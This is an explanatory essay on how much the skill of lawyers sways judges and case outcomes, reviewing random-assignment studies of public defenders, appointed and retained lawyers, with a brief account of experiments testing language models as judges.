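# How much the quality of advocacy sways human adjudicators, and what that implies for AI judges

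## What it means for an adjudicator to be persuadable

An adjudicator settles a dispute without being a party to it. Adjudicators may be judges, jurors, arbitrators or tribunal members, and researchers have begun to test AI models in the same role. Each side usually puts its case through an advocate, meaning anyone, human or AI, who argues for that side. Legal systems depend on advocates to bring out the facts and the law, but they are also meant to produce outcomes that don't depend on who did the arguing. Lawyers differ in ability, though, and scholars have tried since at least the early 1970s to measure how those differences affect results.

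Suppose a tenant stops paying rent after her boiler fails, and the landlord asks a court to evict her. The lease allows her to withhold rent while the heating is out if she has given notice of the fault "in writing". She sent text messages. The judge has the lease, the rent account and two years of messages between the parties, and nobody disputes that they are genuine.

Suppose the tenant's lawyer argues badly. He says, at length and in no clear order, that a text message is a kind of writing. The judge decides that the lease means a letter and orders the eviction. Now suppose a better lawyer argues the same case. She makes the same point in two plain sentences, then shows the judge a text from the previous year in which the tenant reported a leak. The landlord had responded by sending a plumber, so he had treated a text as good notice before. The judge refuses the eviction. The parties,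 the lease and the documents are the same in both hearings, and it is hard to say how far the results may properly differ.

Persuadability is how far an adjudicator's decision changes with the quality of the advocacy when the merits and the record stay the same. The merits are the facts and law of the case, apart from how well either side presents them. The record is the evidence and documents before the adjudicator, which may be less than the whole truth. If the same side would win sixty of a hundred such hearings with an abler lawyer and fifty with a weaker one, the judge is somewhat persuadable; if the figures were ninety and ten, she would be very persuadable. Researchers seldom observe the quality of advocacy directly, and usually infer it from a lawyer's results, experience or ratings.

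### The duty to hear both sides

Lawyers call the duty to hear both parties *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for it. Modern courts treat a hearing as something they owe each party out of fairness. The maxim's classical roots also reflect a concern with accuracy, because a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. Fairness would require a hearing even if argument never improved decisions, whereas the accuracy reason depends on argument improving them, which experiments can test. Under either reason, argument must be able to change the result, so a judge who has settled on a conclusion before one party speaks cannot give that party a fair hearing, even if she listens.

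The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats the same requirement as part of the rule of law. His list, reprinted in the collection *Getting to the Rule of Law*, sets out the procedures a government owes to anyone on whom it would impose a penalty or serious loss. They include a tribunal that must act on the evidence and argument presented to it, a right to argue about how the law applies to the case, and a right to hear reasons that respond to those arguments. The right to reasons makes the tribunal's duty easier to enforce, because a judge who has to answer an argument must at least have considered it.

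A persuadable adjudicator need not give both sides the same odds. In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White*, a case about a rule that barred candidates for judicial office from announcing their views on disputed legal issues, the U.S. Supreme Court (2002) distinguished three meanings of judicial impartiality. The usual one is a lack of bias for or against a party. Some people also use the word to mean a lack of any preconception about the law, which would give litigants an equal chance to persuade the court. The Court considered this neither possible nor desirable, since a judge with no views about the law would hardly be qualified. The third meaning is open-mindedness, a willingness to consider opposing views and "remain open to persuasion", which gives each litigant some chance of winning a legal point, though not an equal one. The Court said that open-mindedness might well be desirable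 but did not pursue the question.

Open-mindedness in this sense is a minimum requirement. A judge who reads leases strictly and would find for the tenant only one time in five could still meet it. The requirement does not limit how much the tenant's choice of lawyer may change that figure.

### Independent judgment

Judges have a duty to decide as well as a duty to listen. Societies appoint judges they expect to decide well, as Suttle and Lillis point out, and they expect the decisions to be the judges' own. This matters most where the law does not fully determine the answer. Either reading of "in writing" may be defensible, and the parties have to trust the judge to choose between them for a better reason than which lawyer spoke well.

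Amaya (2025), in *Reasoning in Character*, includes intellectual autonomy among the virtues judges need, meaning that a judge forms an independent view of the case and is not unduly influenced by lawyers or other judges. She also wants judges to be willing to change their position in response to argument, while avoiding both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". She follows the Aristotelian tradition, in which a virtue is often a mean between two vices and finding the mean in a particular case takes practical wisdom. Her account describes a recognisably good judge but gives no figure for how often a decision may change with the lawyer. Suttle and Lillis give no figure either, and regard the question of how much is too much as ultimately political.

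In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, a study of murder cases in Philadelphia, Anderson and Heaton (2012) observe that under nearly every theory of punishment, the defence lawyer's characteristics should not affect the outcome. A sentence meant to give offenders what they deserve should depend on what they did, and one meant to deter should depend on what is needed to discourage the crime. Anderson and Heaton therefore call the lawyer's effect pure "noise". They cite Attorney General Robert Jackson's complaint, made around 1940, that a punishment should not depend on "a purely fortuitous circumstance". Jackson was referring to which judge happened to sentence a defendant, but a defendant to whom a court assigns a lawyer faces much the same kind of luck.

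A strict version of this view is hard to reconcile with the duty to hear both sides. If argument can change a decision, and some lawyers argue better than others, then the choice of lawyer will sometimes change the decision. A judge could prevent this only by working out every good argument that a weak lawyer had missed, and few judges have the time. Some persuadability is therefore unavoidable if judges are to listen at all. Noise is still a good reason to keep the effect small, but it does not prove that a judge who is swayed at all is at fault.

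How much advocacy sways a decision depends partly on the question before the court. On a straightforward question, Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to find the right answer whatever the advocates say, so if changing the lawyer changes the decision, one of the two decisions is wrong. On a hard question, where competent experts disagree, there is no agreed answer to check the decision against, and argument can influence the decision more.

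Low persuadability is also not a virtue in itself, since a judge who decided cases by tossing a coin would be unmoved by good advocacy. Suttle and Lillis make the general point that an adjudicator may seem unmoved either because it holds to its own analysis or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one, and anyone choosing a judge would want to know which reason applies.

### Four channels from lawyer to outcome

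The tenant had the more skilled lawyer, who won by argument alone. Lawyers also help their clients in ways that have little to do with argument, as the same dispute can illustrate.

One way lawyers affect outcomes is by bargaining before any decision. The tenant's lawyer might telephone the landlord's lawyer and agree that the tenant will pay half the arrears and stay, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide. In criminal cases the equivalent is the plea bargain, in which the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence. Anderson and Heaton found that the lawyers who got better results in Philadelphia also had more clients who pleaded guilty, but they could not establish whether those lawyers negotiated better, tried cases better or were better at choosing which cases to try.

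A lawyer can also find and produce evidence. Suppose the tenant once wrote the landlord a letter about the boiler and has forgotten it. A careful lawyer goes through the tenant's papers, finds a copy and puts it before the court. The letter changes the record but not the merits, since it existed all along. Even a judge who ignored both lawyers' arguments would now rule for the tenant. In larger cases investigators and expert witnesses do much of this work, and a lawyer who can call on them has an advantage before anyone addresses the court.

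Procedure can also decide a case. If the tenant misses the deadline for her reply, the landlord may win by default and nobody will read the text messages. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur combined 17 studies of lawyers in civil cases and concluded that their impact came mostly from helping with fairly simple procedures and handling the relationships involved in getting things done. Deep knowledge of the law explained little of it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, she said lawyers seem to understand "how to move paper around" and which office to visit when. Lawyers can also change an adjudicator's behaviour before arguing anything. Sandefur said the mere arrival of a lawyer can prompt a crowded eviction or immigration court to follow its own rules.

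The remaining channel is argument on a fixed record, and it is the only one that persuades the adjudicator in the narrow sense. If the judge were replaced by one who read the record carefully but ignored everything the advocates said about it, the settlement would still keep the tenant in her home, the forgotten letter would still win her case, and the missed deadline would still lose it. Only the effect of the difference between the two lawyers' speeches about text messages would disappear.

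The channels affect one another. A landlord who expects the judge to be swayed by a good speech will offer better terms to a tenant whose lawyer speaks well, so a judge's persuadability can influence settlements that she never sees. Even so, good lawyers could get much better results than bad ones even if judges were hardly persuadable, because they might win by presenting better evidence or meeting deadlines.

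Research on human lawyers often cannot separate these possibilities. *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise (2016)* criticizes much of the work on representation in civil cases for looking at outcomes and exploring very little how the parties reached them. Such work can show that lawyers affect outcomes, but showing that they do so by changing judges' minds requires a design in which every adjudicator sees the same evidence.

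### New points and better wording

Even on a fixed record, an advocate can persuade in two ways. Suttle and Lillis distinguish making a point that the other advocate did not make from making the same point more convincingly, whether through style, logical structure or something else. The tenant's better lawyer did both. She added substance by showing that the landlord had once acted on a text. Her predecessor never mentioned that text, and a busy judge might have missed it among two years of messages. Her predecessor had made the argument about writing, but clumsily, so she improved only its form when she put it into two plain sentences.

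The distinction matters because the reasons for listening to advocates support being swayed by new points more than by better wording. A new point may be one the judge had not thought of, and Suttle and Lillis think it plausible that hearing it improves her decision. Better wording makes her more likely to agree without telling her anything more about the case. An adjudicator who responded to new points and ignored polish would come close to meeting both demands on a judge. One who was swayed by polish would be persuadable in the way that prompts the complaint about noise.

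In practice the line is blurred. Clear order can help a tired judge to grasp a point that she would otherwise have missed, and then the form has done some of the work of substance. A new point can also mislead, especially if the opposing advocate is too weak to answer it. Nor do readers agree on what counts as a separate point. Suttle and Lillis had two research assistants count the distinct arguments in fifty short legal submissions, and the two arrived at the same number only once. (Sandefur's term "substantive expertise" is a different idea. As the review site Jotwell explains, it covers an understanding of legal procedures as well as of statutes, doctrines and past cases.)

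### The lawyers and the AI judges

Studies of criminal courts compare lawyers by how they come to the case and who pays them. A public defender is a salaried lawyer in a publicly funded office that represents defendants who cannot pay. An appointed lawyer is a private lawyer assigned by the court and paid from public funds, by the case or by the hour. A retained lawyer is a private lawyer chosen and paid by the client. When lawyers and clients choose each other, a lawyer's success partly reflects the cases he takes, so Anderson and Heaton and others look for courts that assign lawyers by lot or rotation.

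The AI judges in the experiments are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to whatever a user writes. Suttle and Lillis gave each judge model a summary of the facts, the central legal issue and one argument for each side. They asked it to reason step by step about which party should win in a court of the relevant country, and to end with a line containing only that party's name. Four language models, the advocate models, had written the arguments under instructions to make the strongest honest case for one party. Three of those four also served as judge models.

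In this experiment, the advocates can't settle, call a new witness or miss a deadline. An advocate model can affect the result only through what it writes about facts the judge model already has. The experiment therefore measures persuasion in the narrow sense, which most studies of human lawyers don't separate from everything else a lawyer does.

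## How much outcomes differ between individual lawyers

Suppose prosecutors drop 70% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, whoever the defence lawyer is. A lawyer with 75 easy cases and 25 hard ones would have about 60 dropped, while a lawyer with 25 easy cases and 75 hard ones would have about 40 dropped. The first lawyer's record would look much better, although the two are equally good.

Abrams and Yoon (2007) explain in *The Luck of the Draw* that clients look for the best lawyer they can afford and lawyers look for clients with strong cases, so a good lawyer's record may overstate her skill. Economists call this a selection problem. It can also make a well-known defender's record understate her skill, if she attracts people in desperate trouble. Researchers can adjust for differences recorded in court files, such as the charge, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how convincing the main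 witness was. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017) found that the same lawyers in a large Texas jurisdiction got different results when a court assigned them a case than when the client hired them.

Following clients who change lawyers doesn't isolate the lawyer's effect, because clients choose when to change. *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction* (2026) studied Philadelphia landlords who moved to one of the top ten eviction lawyers. Of the 61,769 cases that at first appeared to fit, only 2,091 involved a real change of lawyer. In the others, the landlord's existing lawyer had risen into the top ten. About two-thirds of the apparent effect on settlements also appeared among landlords who had not switched, and the study does not treat its estimates as clean causal effects.

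### Random assignment and lawyer value-added

A court or a public defender's office can remove the selection problem by assigning cases randomly or in rotation. Over many cases, each lawyer gets about the same mix of easy and hard ones, including cases that are hard for reasons nobody recorded. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compares federal judges in the same way, and in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* it likens the method to a vaccine trial.

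Once assignment is random, the researcher can estimate each lawyer's effect with a regression. The one Abrams and Yoon used amounts to this:

Y = α + βᵢ + mₜ + e

Y is the outcome of a case, such as the sentence in months. The constant α sets the general level, βᵢ is the effect of lawyer i, mₜ is the effect of the month the case began, and e covers everything else about the case. To estimate the lawyers' effects, the researcher gives each lawyer an indicator, a variable equal to one in that lawyer's cases and zero in all others. A lawyer's value-added, a term from research on schoolteachers, is βᵢ measured against the average lawyer.

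The estimates will differ even if the lawyers are equally able, because some will have had better luck. The usual check is a Wald test, which produces an F-statistic, roughly the variation between lawyers divided by the variation expected from chance. A value near one is no evidence that the lawyers differ. Court data often violate the test's assumptions about errors, and the test can find differences too readily. A safer method is to simulate assigning cases to lawyers at random and see how often the simulated gaps are as wide as the real ones. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020), a study of small claims courts in São Paulo, used simulation for this reason when checking whether cases were assigned to judges at random.

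Showing that lawyers differ is easier than showing which ones are good. Suppose that half of all cases in a county end in dismissal. Lawyer A has had 25 cases, of which 16 ended in dismissal, or 64%. Lawyer B has had 400 cases and 224 dismissals, or 56%. A looks better, but 25 cases is very few. The standard remedy is to shrink each lawyer's estimate toward the average by multiplying it by

λ = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²/N)

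where σᵤ² is the true variance between lawyers, σₑ² is the variance between one lawyer's cases and N is the number of cases. Say the true standard deviation between lawyers is 5 percentage points, so that σᵤ² is 0.0025. For an outcome that happens half the time, σₑ² is 0.25. Then λ is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A's lead of 14 points over the average shrinks to 2.8, while B's lead of 6 points shrinks only to 4.8. The best guess is now that B is the better lawyer.

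### Public defenders in Las Vegas

Abrams and Yoon contacted more than fifty public defender offices across the United States, and the overwhelming majority did not assign cases at random. The office in Clark County, Nevada, which gets almost all its cases from Las Vegas, adopted random assignment after a scandal. An inexperienced lawyer from the office had defended Roberto Miranda, who was sentenced to death for murder. The Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1996 because of the poor representation, and Miranda sued. The county commissioned a review that criticised, among other things, how the office assigned cases, and the county later paid Miranda $5 million.

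Under the new system, team leaders assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance. The court then filled those dates with cases as they came in, so nobody knew the defendant or the charge when choosing the lawyer. The same lawyer normally kept the case to the end. Abrams and Yoon studied 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005, divided among 76 lawyers. They left out death penalty and child sex cases, which the office did not assign at random. Simulations showed no significant tendency for particular lawyers to get defendants of a particular sex, age or race. Abrams and Yoon did not report the same check for the type of charge, and the data they describe include no criminal records, so the evidence that the system worked as intended rests partly on its design.

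The lawyers' results varied widely. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points higher for clients of a lawyer at the 10th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 90th. The average sentence was about 7 months, counting defendants who served no time as zero, and the gap between the same two lawyers was 5.8 months. (The article's introduction gives 1.2 months for this comparison, which is also its figure for the effect of ten years' experience. A later paper by the same authors gives 5.3 months, so the larger figure is probably the intended one.)

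These gaps include some luck, since Abrams and Yoon do not describe shrinking their estimates to correct for chance. The F-statistic for going to jail or prison was 2.5, so about three-fifths of the variance between lawyers reflected real differences, which puts the true gap nearer 11 points than 14. The correction for sentence length is larger. Sentences varied so much from case to case that equally able lawyers with 156 cases each, the office average, would show a gap of roughly 4.5 months by chance. Removing that chance variation leaves a real gap of three to four months, still about half the average sentence.

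In *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), Abrams and Yoon doubled the share of variation in sentences they could explain when they added the lawyer indicators to the characteristics of the case and the defendant. The starting share was probably low. In the 2007 article, a regression on the month, the case and a few facts about the lawyer explained only 9% of the variation in sentences. Much of the increase may also come from a handful of lawyers whose clients received very long sentences on average, because explained variation depends on squared differences, which give extreme averages great weight. A few extreme averages would also explain why the F-statistic for sentence length was 19, far higher than a gap of 5.8 months would suggest.

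Abrams and Yoon also found that a lawyer with ten more years in the office obtained sentences 1.2 months shorter on average, a reduction of 17%. Neither the rank of a lawyer's law school nor the lawyer's gender made a significant difference to either outcome. The finding on law schools applies only to lawyers the office had hired. If the office took graduates of lower-ranked schools only when they were impressive in other ways, school rank would seem to matter less than it does among lawyers generally. Hispanic lawyers obtained shorter sentences than black or white lawyers, by up to 26%. Abrams and Yoon could not explain this, but suggest that the office may have attracted unusually able Hispanic applicants.

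Some of the experienced lawyers' advantage seems to come from bargaining. Far fewer than 5% of the office's felony cases went to trial. Among the cases with a recorded plea, 74% of defendants pleaded guilty to the original charge and the rest to a lesser one. Ten more years of experience lowered the share pleading to the original charge by 3.7 points. Persuading the judge may also have contributed, since judges usually set the sentence after a guilty plea and lawyers can argue over it. The data can't show how much of the gap arose at sentencing.

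### Appointed lawyers in Travis County

Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied misdemeanours, the less serious class of crimes, in the Texas county that contains Austin. The defence lawyers were private practitioners who had joined a court list called the wheel. When a defendant needed a lawyer, the county appointed the next available and eligible one in alphabetical order. The lawyers could not refuse cases.

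Mikdash and colleagues dropped cases in which the wheel might not have assigned lawyers at random. Judges could override the wheel before 2015, so the researchers removed those appointments. A defendant who spoke only Spanish might get a Spanish-speaking lawyer, so they removed defendants whose surnames suggested they were Hispanic. They also dropped lawyers with very few charges, and assault charges, because these often come with felonies that some of the lawyers could not take. This left 20,895 charges and 180 lawyers, and they compared lawyers only within the same court and month. Within those groups, the type of charge and the defendant's age, sex, race and record did not predict how good a lawyer the defendant got.

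They measured a lawyer's quality by how often the lawyer's cases ended in dismissal, counting acquittals as dismissals and applying shrinkage to the estimates. About 53% of charges ended that way. A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised that figure by 2.4 percentage points, and moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised it by about 6 points. A one-standard-deviation improvement also cut the chance of a jail sentence by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 33%, but had no detectable effect on sentence length.

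The spread of 2.4 points may be an overestimate, even after shrinkage. Before shrinkage, Mikdash and colleagues report a spread of 4.5 points, but chance alone would produce a spread of about 4.6 points among equally good lawyers with 116 charges each, the average caseload in the study. Their controls for court, month and charge remove some of this chance variation, so the lawyers may still have differed, but perhaps not by as much as 2.4 points. The result for jail is better evidence that they differed, because Mikdash and colleagues rated each lawyer in a given month using only charges from other months. A lucky month therefore could not raise a lawyer's rating for that month.

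The choice of lawyer seemed to matter more for Black defendants. A lawyer one standard deviation better increased dismissals by about 4 points for Black defendants and about 2 for White defendants. In the main estimates, having a lawyer from the top tenth rather than the rest increased dismissals by 8 or 9 points more for Black defendants than for White ones. The lawyers who did well for Black clients were hardly better than average for White clients. Mikdash and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in what the lawyers were good at. But the same pattern would appear if the estimates mostly reflected luck, which is a concern because each lawyer had only about 39 charges against Black defendants. Luck is less of a problem for the comparison between the top tenth and the rest, which ranks lawyers on their results for all clients together.

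Mikdash and colleagues found that the top lawyers' extra advantage for Black defendants appeared before trial. These lawyers raised pretrial dismissals for Black defendants by about 9 points more than for White ones, and their Black clients' cases also ended sooner. There was no clear difference in how often they filed motions or went to trial, although those estimates are imprecise. The advantage was concentrated in charges that are hard to prove because they depend on intent or a subjective judgment, such as disorderly conduct. The extra gain in dismissals was 15 points for these charges, compared with about 5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for charges that usually come with clear evidence, such as drug possession or driving without a valid licence. Mikdash and colleagues conclude that the advantage more likely comes from dealings with prosecutors than from dealings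 with judges or jurors.

This evidence concerns only the additional benefit to Black defendants. The overall differences between lawyers probably also arose mostly before trial, since about 93% of dismissals happened then and only 7% of charges reached trial. A lawyer who persuades a prosecutor to drop a doubtful charge has persuaded an opponent, not an adjudicator. Still, the effect was concentrated in doubtful charges, which fits the expectation that advocacy has more influence where the right answer is unclear.

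### Whether experience helps

Experience helped lawyers in Las Vegas, but Mikdash and colleagues report that the better lawyers in Travis County were less experienced (see table).

| | Las Vegas | Travis County |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Salaried public defenders | Private lawyers on the court's list |
| Cases | Felonies | Misdemeanours |
| Measure of experience | Years in the office | Years since law school |
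| Difference associated with ten more years | Sentences 1.2 months shorter; 1.7 points fewer defendants jailed | 0.3 points fewer dismissals, indistinguishable from zero |

The conflict is smaller than it sounds. Mikdash and colleagues found that each additional decade of experience was associated with a fall in value-added of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but equivalent to only about 0.05 points of dismissals. They found no significant relationship when they compared experience directly with dismissals, which is the result in the table. The Travis County data are therefore better evidence that experience makes little difference there than that it does harm.

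The two studies also measured experience differently, in Las Vegas as years in one office and in Travis County as years since law school. Years in one office bring familiarity with the local prosecutors and judges, which years since law school may not. Some of the Las Vegas lawyers had been there only a year or so, when people learn fastest. The average Travis County lawyer had graduated 21 years earlier, and another decade may add little by then. Experience may also help more with felony sentences than with misdemeanour dismissals.

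Which lawyers stay in the job could matter as much as what they learn. If the ablest private lawyers give up appointed work once they can attract paying clients, experienced appointed lawyers could be weaker on average than beginners, even if every lawyer improves with practice. Mikdash and colleagues think this general kind of selection is important. Abrams and Yoon similarly note that in Las Vegas, the benefit of experience would look larger than it was if weaker public defenders were more likely to leave, and smaller if stronger ones were. Neither study compares the same lawyers early and late in their careers, which would help separate the effects of learning from those of departures.

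In Travis County, lawyers' experience, law school and race together explained only 8% of the variation in their value-added, so a defendant who knew all three would still have little idea how good his lawyer was.

### Lawyers compared with judges

Defendants also get their judge by luck, as Attorney General Jackson complained, and researchers have measured differences between judges with the same methods. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used the random assignment of cases in federal courthouses to compare judges' sentences from 2000 to 2009. Federal judges had to follow detailed sentencing guidelines until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Before that decision, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence. After two decisions in 2007 loosened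 the rules further, such a judge added 5.3 months.

The equivalent figure for lawyers in Las Vegas is about 1.4 months after allowing for chance, so judges seem to matter more when the effect is measured in months. But federal sentences are much longer. An earlier estimate that Yang cites put the typical difference between judges at 3.9 months, or 11%, which implies an average sentence of about 35 months. If that average still held, one standard deviation between judges was about 7% of a sentence before *Booker* and 15% after the 2007 decisions. One standard deviation between lawyers in Las Vegas was about 20% of a sentence.

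The Travis County results suggest the opposite. Taken at face value, a spread of 2.4 points means lawyers accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in dismissals. Another study that Yang cites found that judges accounted for 2.32% of the variation in federal sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% under them. All these shares are low because most of the variation comes from the cases themselves. Even so, being assigned a worse lawyer or a harsher judge can matter a great deal to an individual defendant.

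Comparing lawyers and judges within one court avoids mixing federal and state cases. When Abrams and Yoon added indicators for the judge to their 2007 regression, the share of variation in Las Vegas sentences that it explained rose from 9% to 11%. This increase is much smaller than the doubling they later reported for lawyers, which suggests that the lawyer mattered more than the judge in that court, although the two regressions were not identical. However, they did not test whether cases were assigned to judges at random, and courts don't always assign them that way. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) found that landlords' and tenants' lawyers were both unevenly spread across judges in Philadelphia's eviction court. The judge accounted for 0.6% to 2% of the variation in the outcomes it examined, and some of that may reflect which cases and lawyers each judge got.

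## Public defenders, appointed lawyers and retained lawyers

The lawyers in the Las Vegas study all worked for one office, and those in the Travis County study all took cases from one court list. Most research on defence lawyers instead compares public defenders, appointed lawyers and retained lawyers as groups. The groups differ in pay, support and clients, so one group may get better results than another without arguing better.

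The older studies contradict one another. Anderson and Heaton list more than a dozen, nearly all without random assignment. Stover and Eckart found in 1975 that public defenders and private lawyers performed about equally, but Champion found in 1989 that retained lawyers got better results than public defenders. Hartley, Miller and Spohn found in 2010 that having a public defender rather than a private lawyer generally had no direct effect on whether defendants were locked up or for how long. Cohen found in 2011 that defendants with appointed lawyers did worse than those with either public defenders or retained lawyers.

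Some of this disagreement may be real, since the studies covered different courts. But selection can also distort the comparison in either direction. In San Francisco, it made public defenders look better. Their office takes most defendants who cannot pay, and appointed lawyers take those it has to refuse because of a conflict of interest. Conflicts are more common in serious cases, so the appointed lawyers' clients face harsher charges. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?* (2022), found that public defenders' clients got prison terms about 33% shorter than appointed lawyers' clients did. The gap fell to 18% after he adjusted for the charges and the defendant's record and background, and to about 10% when he compared only people charged in the same case. But that last comparison left out everyone charged alone. Among people charged with others, the adjusted gap was already about 10% before he compared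 them within the same case, so selection may not explain the whole fall from 18%.

When Anderson and Heaton adjusted for recorded characteristics in Philadelphia, as most earlier studies had done, public defenders seemed to make no difference to murder convictions. Using a method based on random assignment, they found that public defenders' clients were 11 percentage points less likely to be convicted of murder. The older method missed this difference because of selection, and in the other city it would have exaggerated the public defenders' advantage.

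### Random assignment when defendants change lawyers

From April 1993, Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender, a nonprofit called the Defender Association, and the rest to appointed lawyers. A court clerk kept the count in a log book, which left little room for discretion. Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005, of whom 480 went first to the public defender. That is less than a fifth because the clerk skipped the office's turn when it had an obvious conflict, such as already representing a co-defendant. The two groups looked similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, and the few differences were consistent with chance.

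Many defendants then changed lawyers. Some found the money to hire their own, and the public defender gave up other cases when conflicts emerged, taking replacement cases in return. By the formal arraignment, an early hearing on the charges, only 59.2% of the defendants first assigned to the public defender had a public defender, as did 15.5% of those first assigned to an appointed lawyer.

Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the selection problem. Anderson and Heaton used the first assignment as an instrument, which is something that changes the treatment people receive but has no other connection with the outcome. Among every 1,000 defendants, being assigned to the public defender put about 437 more of them in a public defender's hands (592 instead of 155). It also went with 67 fewer life sentences (195 instead of 262). If the assignment mattered only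 because it changed the lawyer, those 437 defendants must account for all 67. Having a public defender therefore cut their chance of a life sentence by about 15 points. In symbols,

effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

where Y is the average outcome, D is the share of defendants with a public defender, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for first assignment to a public defender and to an appointed lawyer. The denominator in Philadelphia is about 0.44.

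If public defenders did useful work for clients they later gave up, the division would overstate their effect. The estimate also applies only to defendants whose lawyer depended on the clerk's count, not to those who would have hired a lawyer anyway.

| Outcome | First assigned to an appointed lawyer | First assigned to a public defender | Estimated effect of a public defender | Same estimate with controls |
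|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −2.0 points | −3.7 points |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −5.1 points | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −15.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +23.6 points | +21.3 points |

Anderson and Heaton summarise their results as 19% fewer murder convictions, 62% fewer life sentences and 24% less expected time in prison. They calculated each percentage by dividing the last column of results by the first, so the 62% is 16.1 points divided by 26.2%. They estimated expected time from how long earlier prisoners of the same age and sentence had served.

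The 19% figure starts from a raw gap of only 2.2 points. Dividing that gap by 0.44, a sound correction for defendants who changed lawyers, gives 5.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding controls for the defendant's background, record and charges raises it to 11 points, or 19% of 56.5%. This increase is less reassuring than the correction, because when assignment is random, controls should make an estimate more precise without changing it much. Here they more than doubled it and left it about as imprecise as before. Defendants assigned to the public defender must have looked, on paper, more likely to be found guilty of murder, which can happen by chance. Some of the controls also describe the charges at a stage when the lawyer might already have influenced them.

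The estimated effect on murder convictions is only just significant with controls, and it is no longer significant once Anderson and Heaton correct for the number of outcomes they tested. The life-sentence result remains significant after the same correction and hardly changes with the controls. The evidence that public defenders prevented life sentences is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevented murder convictions. Death sentences were too rare for the study to measure any effect on them.

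### Public defenders in other courts

Public defenders also did better in the federal courts, though by less. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar 2007) used cases from 1997 to 2001 in districts that are supposed to assign them at random to public defenders or appointed lawyers. Iyengar checked, district by district and year by year, whether a defendant's characteristics and offence predicted the type of lawyer, and dropped the years in which they did, which left about 45,000 cases. Nearly 97% of defendants were found guilty, and the rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for appointed lawyers' clients. Their sentences were also about five months longer. Anderson and Heaton calculate from Iyengar's figures that public defenders shortened sentences by 16%.

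Her test is a weak guarantee of random assignment. If every district had assigned cases at random, about 5% of the district-years would have failed the test by chance, but a third failed. Many districts evidently did not assign cases as they claimed, and some of those probably passed, especially where there were only a few dozen cases to test.

Shem-Tov compared co-defendants instead of relying on a clerk's rotation. A public defender's office usually cannot represent two people charged in the same case, because one may want to blame the other. In San Francisco, the office represented one co-defendant and the rest got appointed lawyers. The co-defendants shared a police investigation and, in about 95% of cases, a courtroom and judge. Among 7,164 defendants charged between 2006 and 2016, public defenders' clients were 3.9 percentage points (6.4%) less likely to be convicted and 1.8 points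 (22%) less likely to go to prison.

Shem-Tov's averages imply that the drop in the number of people imprisoned would by itself produce nearly all of the 10% reduction in prison terms. He counted defendants who avoided prison as having a term of zero, and used a formula that behaves like a logarithm but allows zeros. The figure therefore doesn't mean that public defenders' clients who did go to prison served 10% less.

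This design's weak point is that the public defender chose the client. The lawyer on duty had about an hour to read the police reports and talk to the defendants. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that the office tried to take whoever was in the most trouble, while the local bar association suspected it of taking the easiest client to defend. The defendants' charges, criminal records and demographics show no sign of either. But the lawyer might have learned from the police reports which defendant the witnesses had identified, and the court data don't record that.

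Co-defendants can also affect each other's results. If a public defender gets evidence excluded, everyone in the case may benefit, and the comparison will understate what she achieved. If her client makes a deal to testify against the others, their results get worse and the comparison overstates her effect.

### The same lawyer, appointed and retained

None of these designs can compare public defenders with retained lawyers, because no court assigns retained lawyers at random. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2021) instead compares the same lawyers' appointed and retained cases in Bexar County, Texas, which contains San Antonio. This was possible because courts there appoint private lawyers for almost all defendants who cannot pay, and two-thirds of the lawyers in the data also had paying clients in the same year.

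In a 2017 draft covering about 64,000 felony charges, Agan and colleagues report that defendants with appointed lawyers were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than those with retained lawyers. Differences in the cases and defendants explained 44% of the gap. Differences between the lawyers who did appointed work and those who did not explained little of it, though they explained more of the gaps in some other outcomes. Another 46%, or about 8 points, remained when the same lawyer handled both kinds of case in the same year. Gitelman's 1971 study in Arkansas, by contrast, found that particular lawyers did equally well whether appointed or retained.

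The design removes differences between lawyers but not all differences between clients. A defendant with a promising case may be more willing to borrow money for a lawyer. The estimated disadvantage of having an appointed lawyer grew when local industries declined and more people qualified for one, which is evidence against that explanation. But when Agan and colleagues compared the same defendant across different cases, most of the disadvantage in convictions disappeared, though gaps in incarceration, fines and sentence length remained. They give this test little weight because, they argue, a person who can pay for a lawyer in one case and not in another has probably had other changes in his life. How much of the 8 points is due to the lawyers is still unclear.

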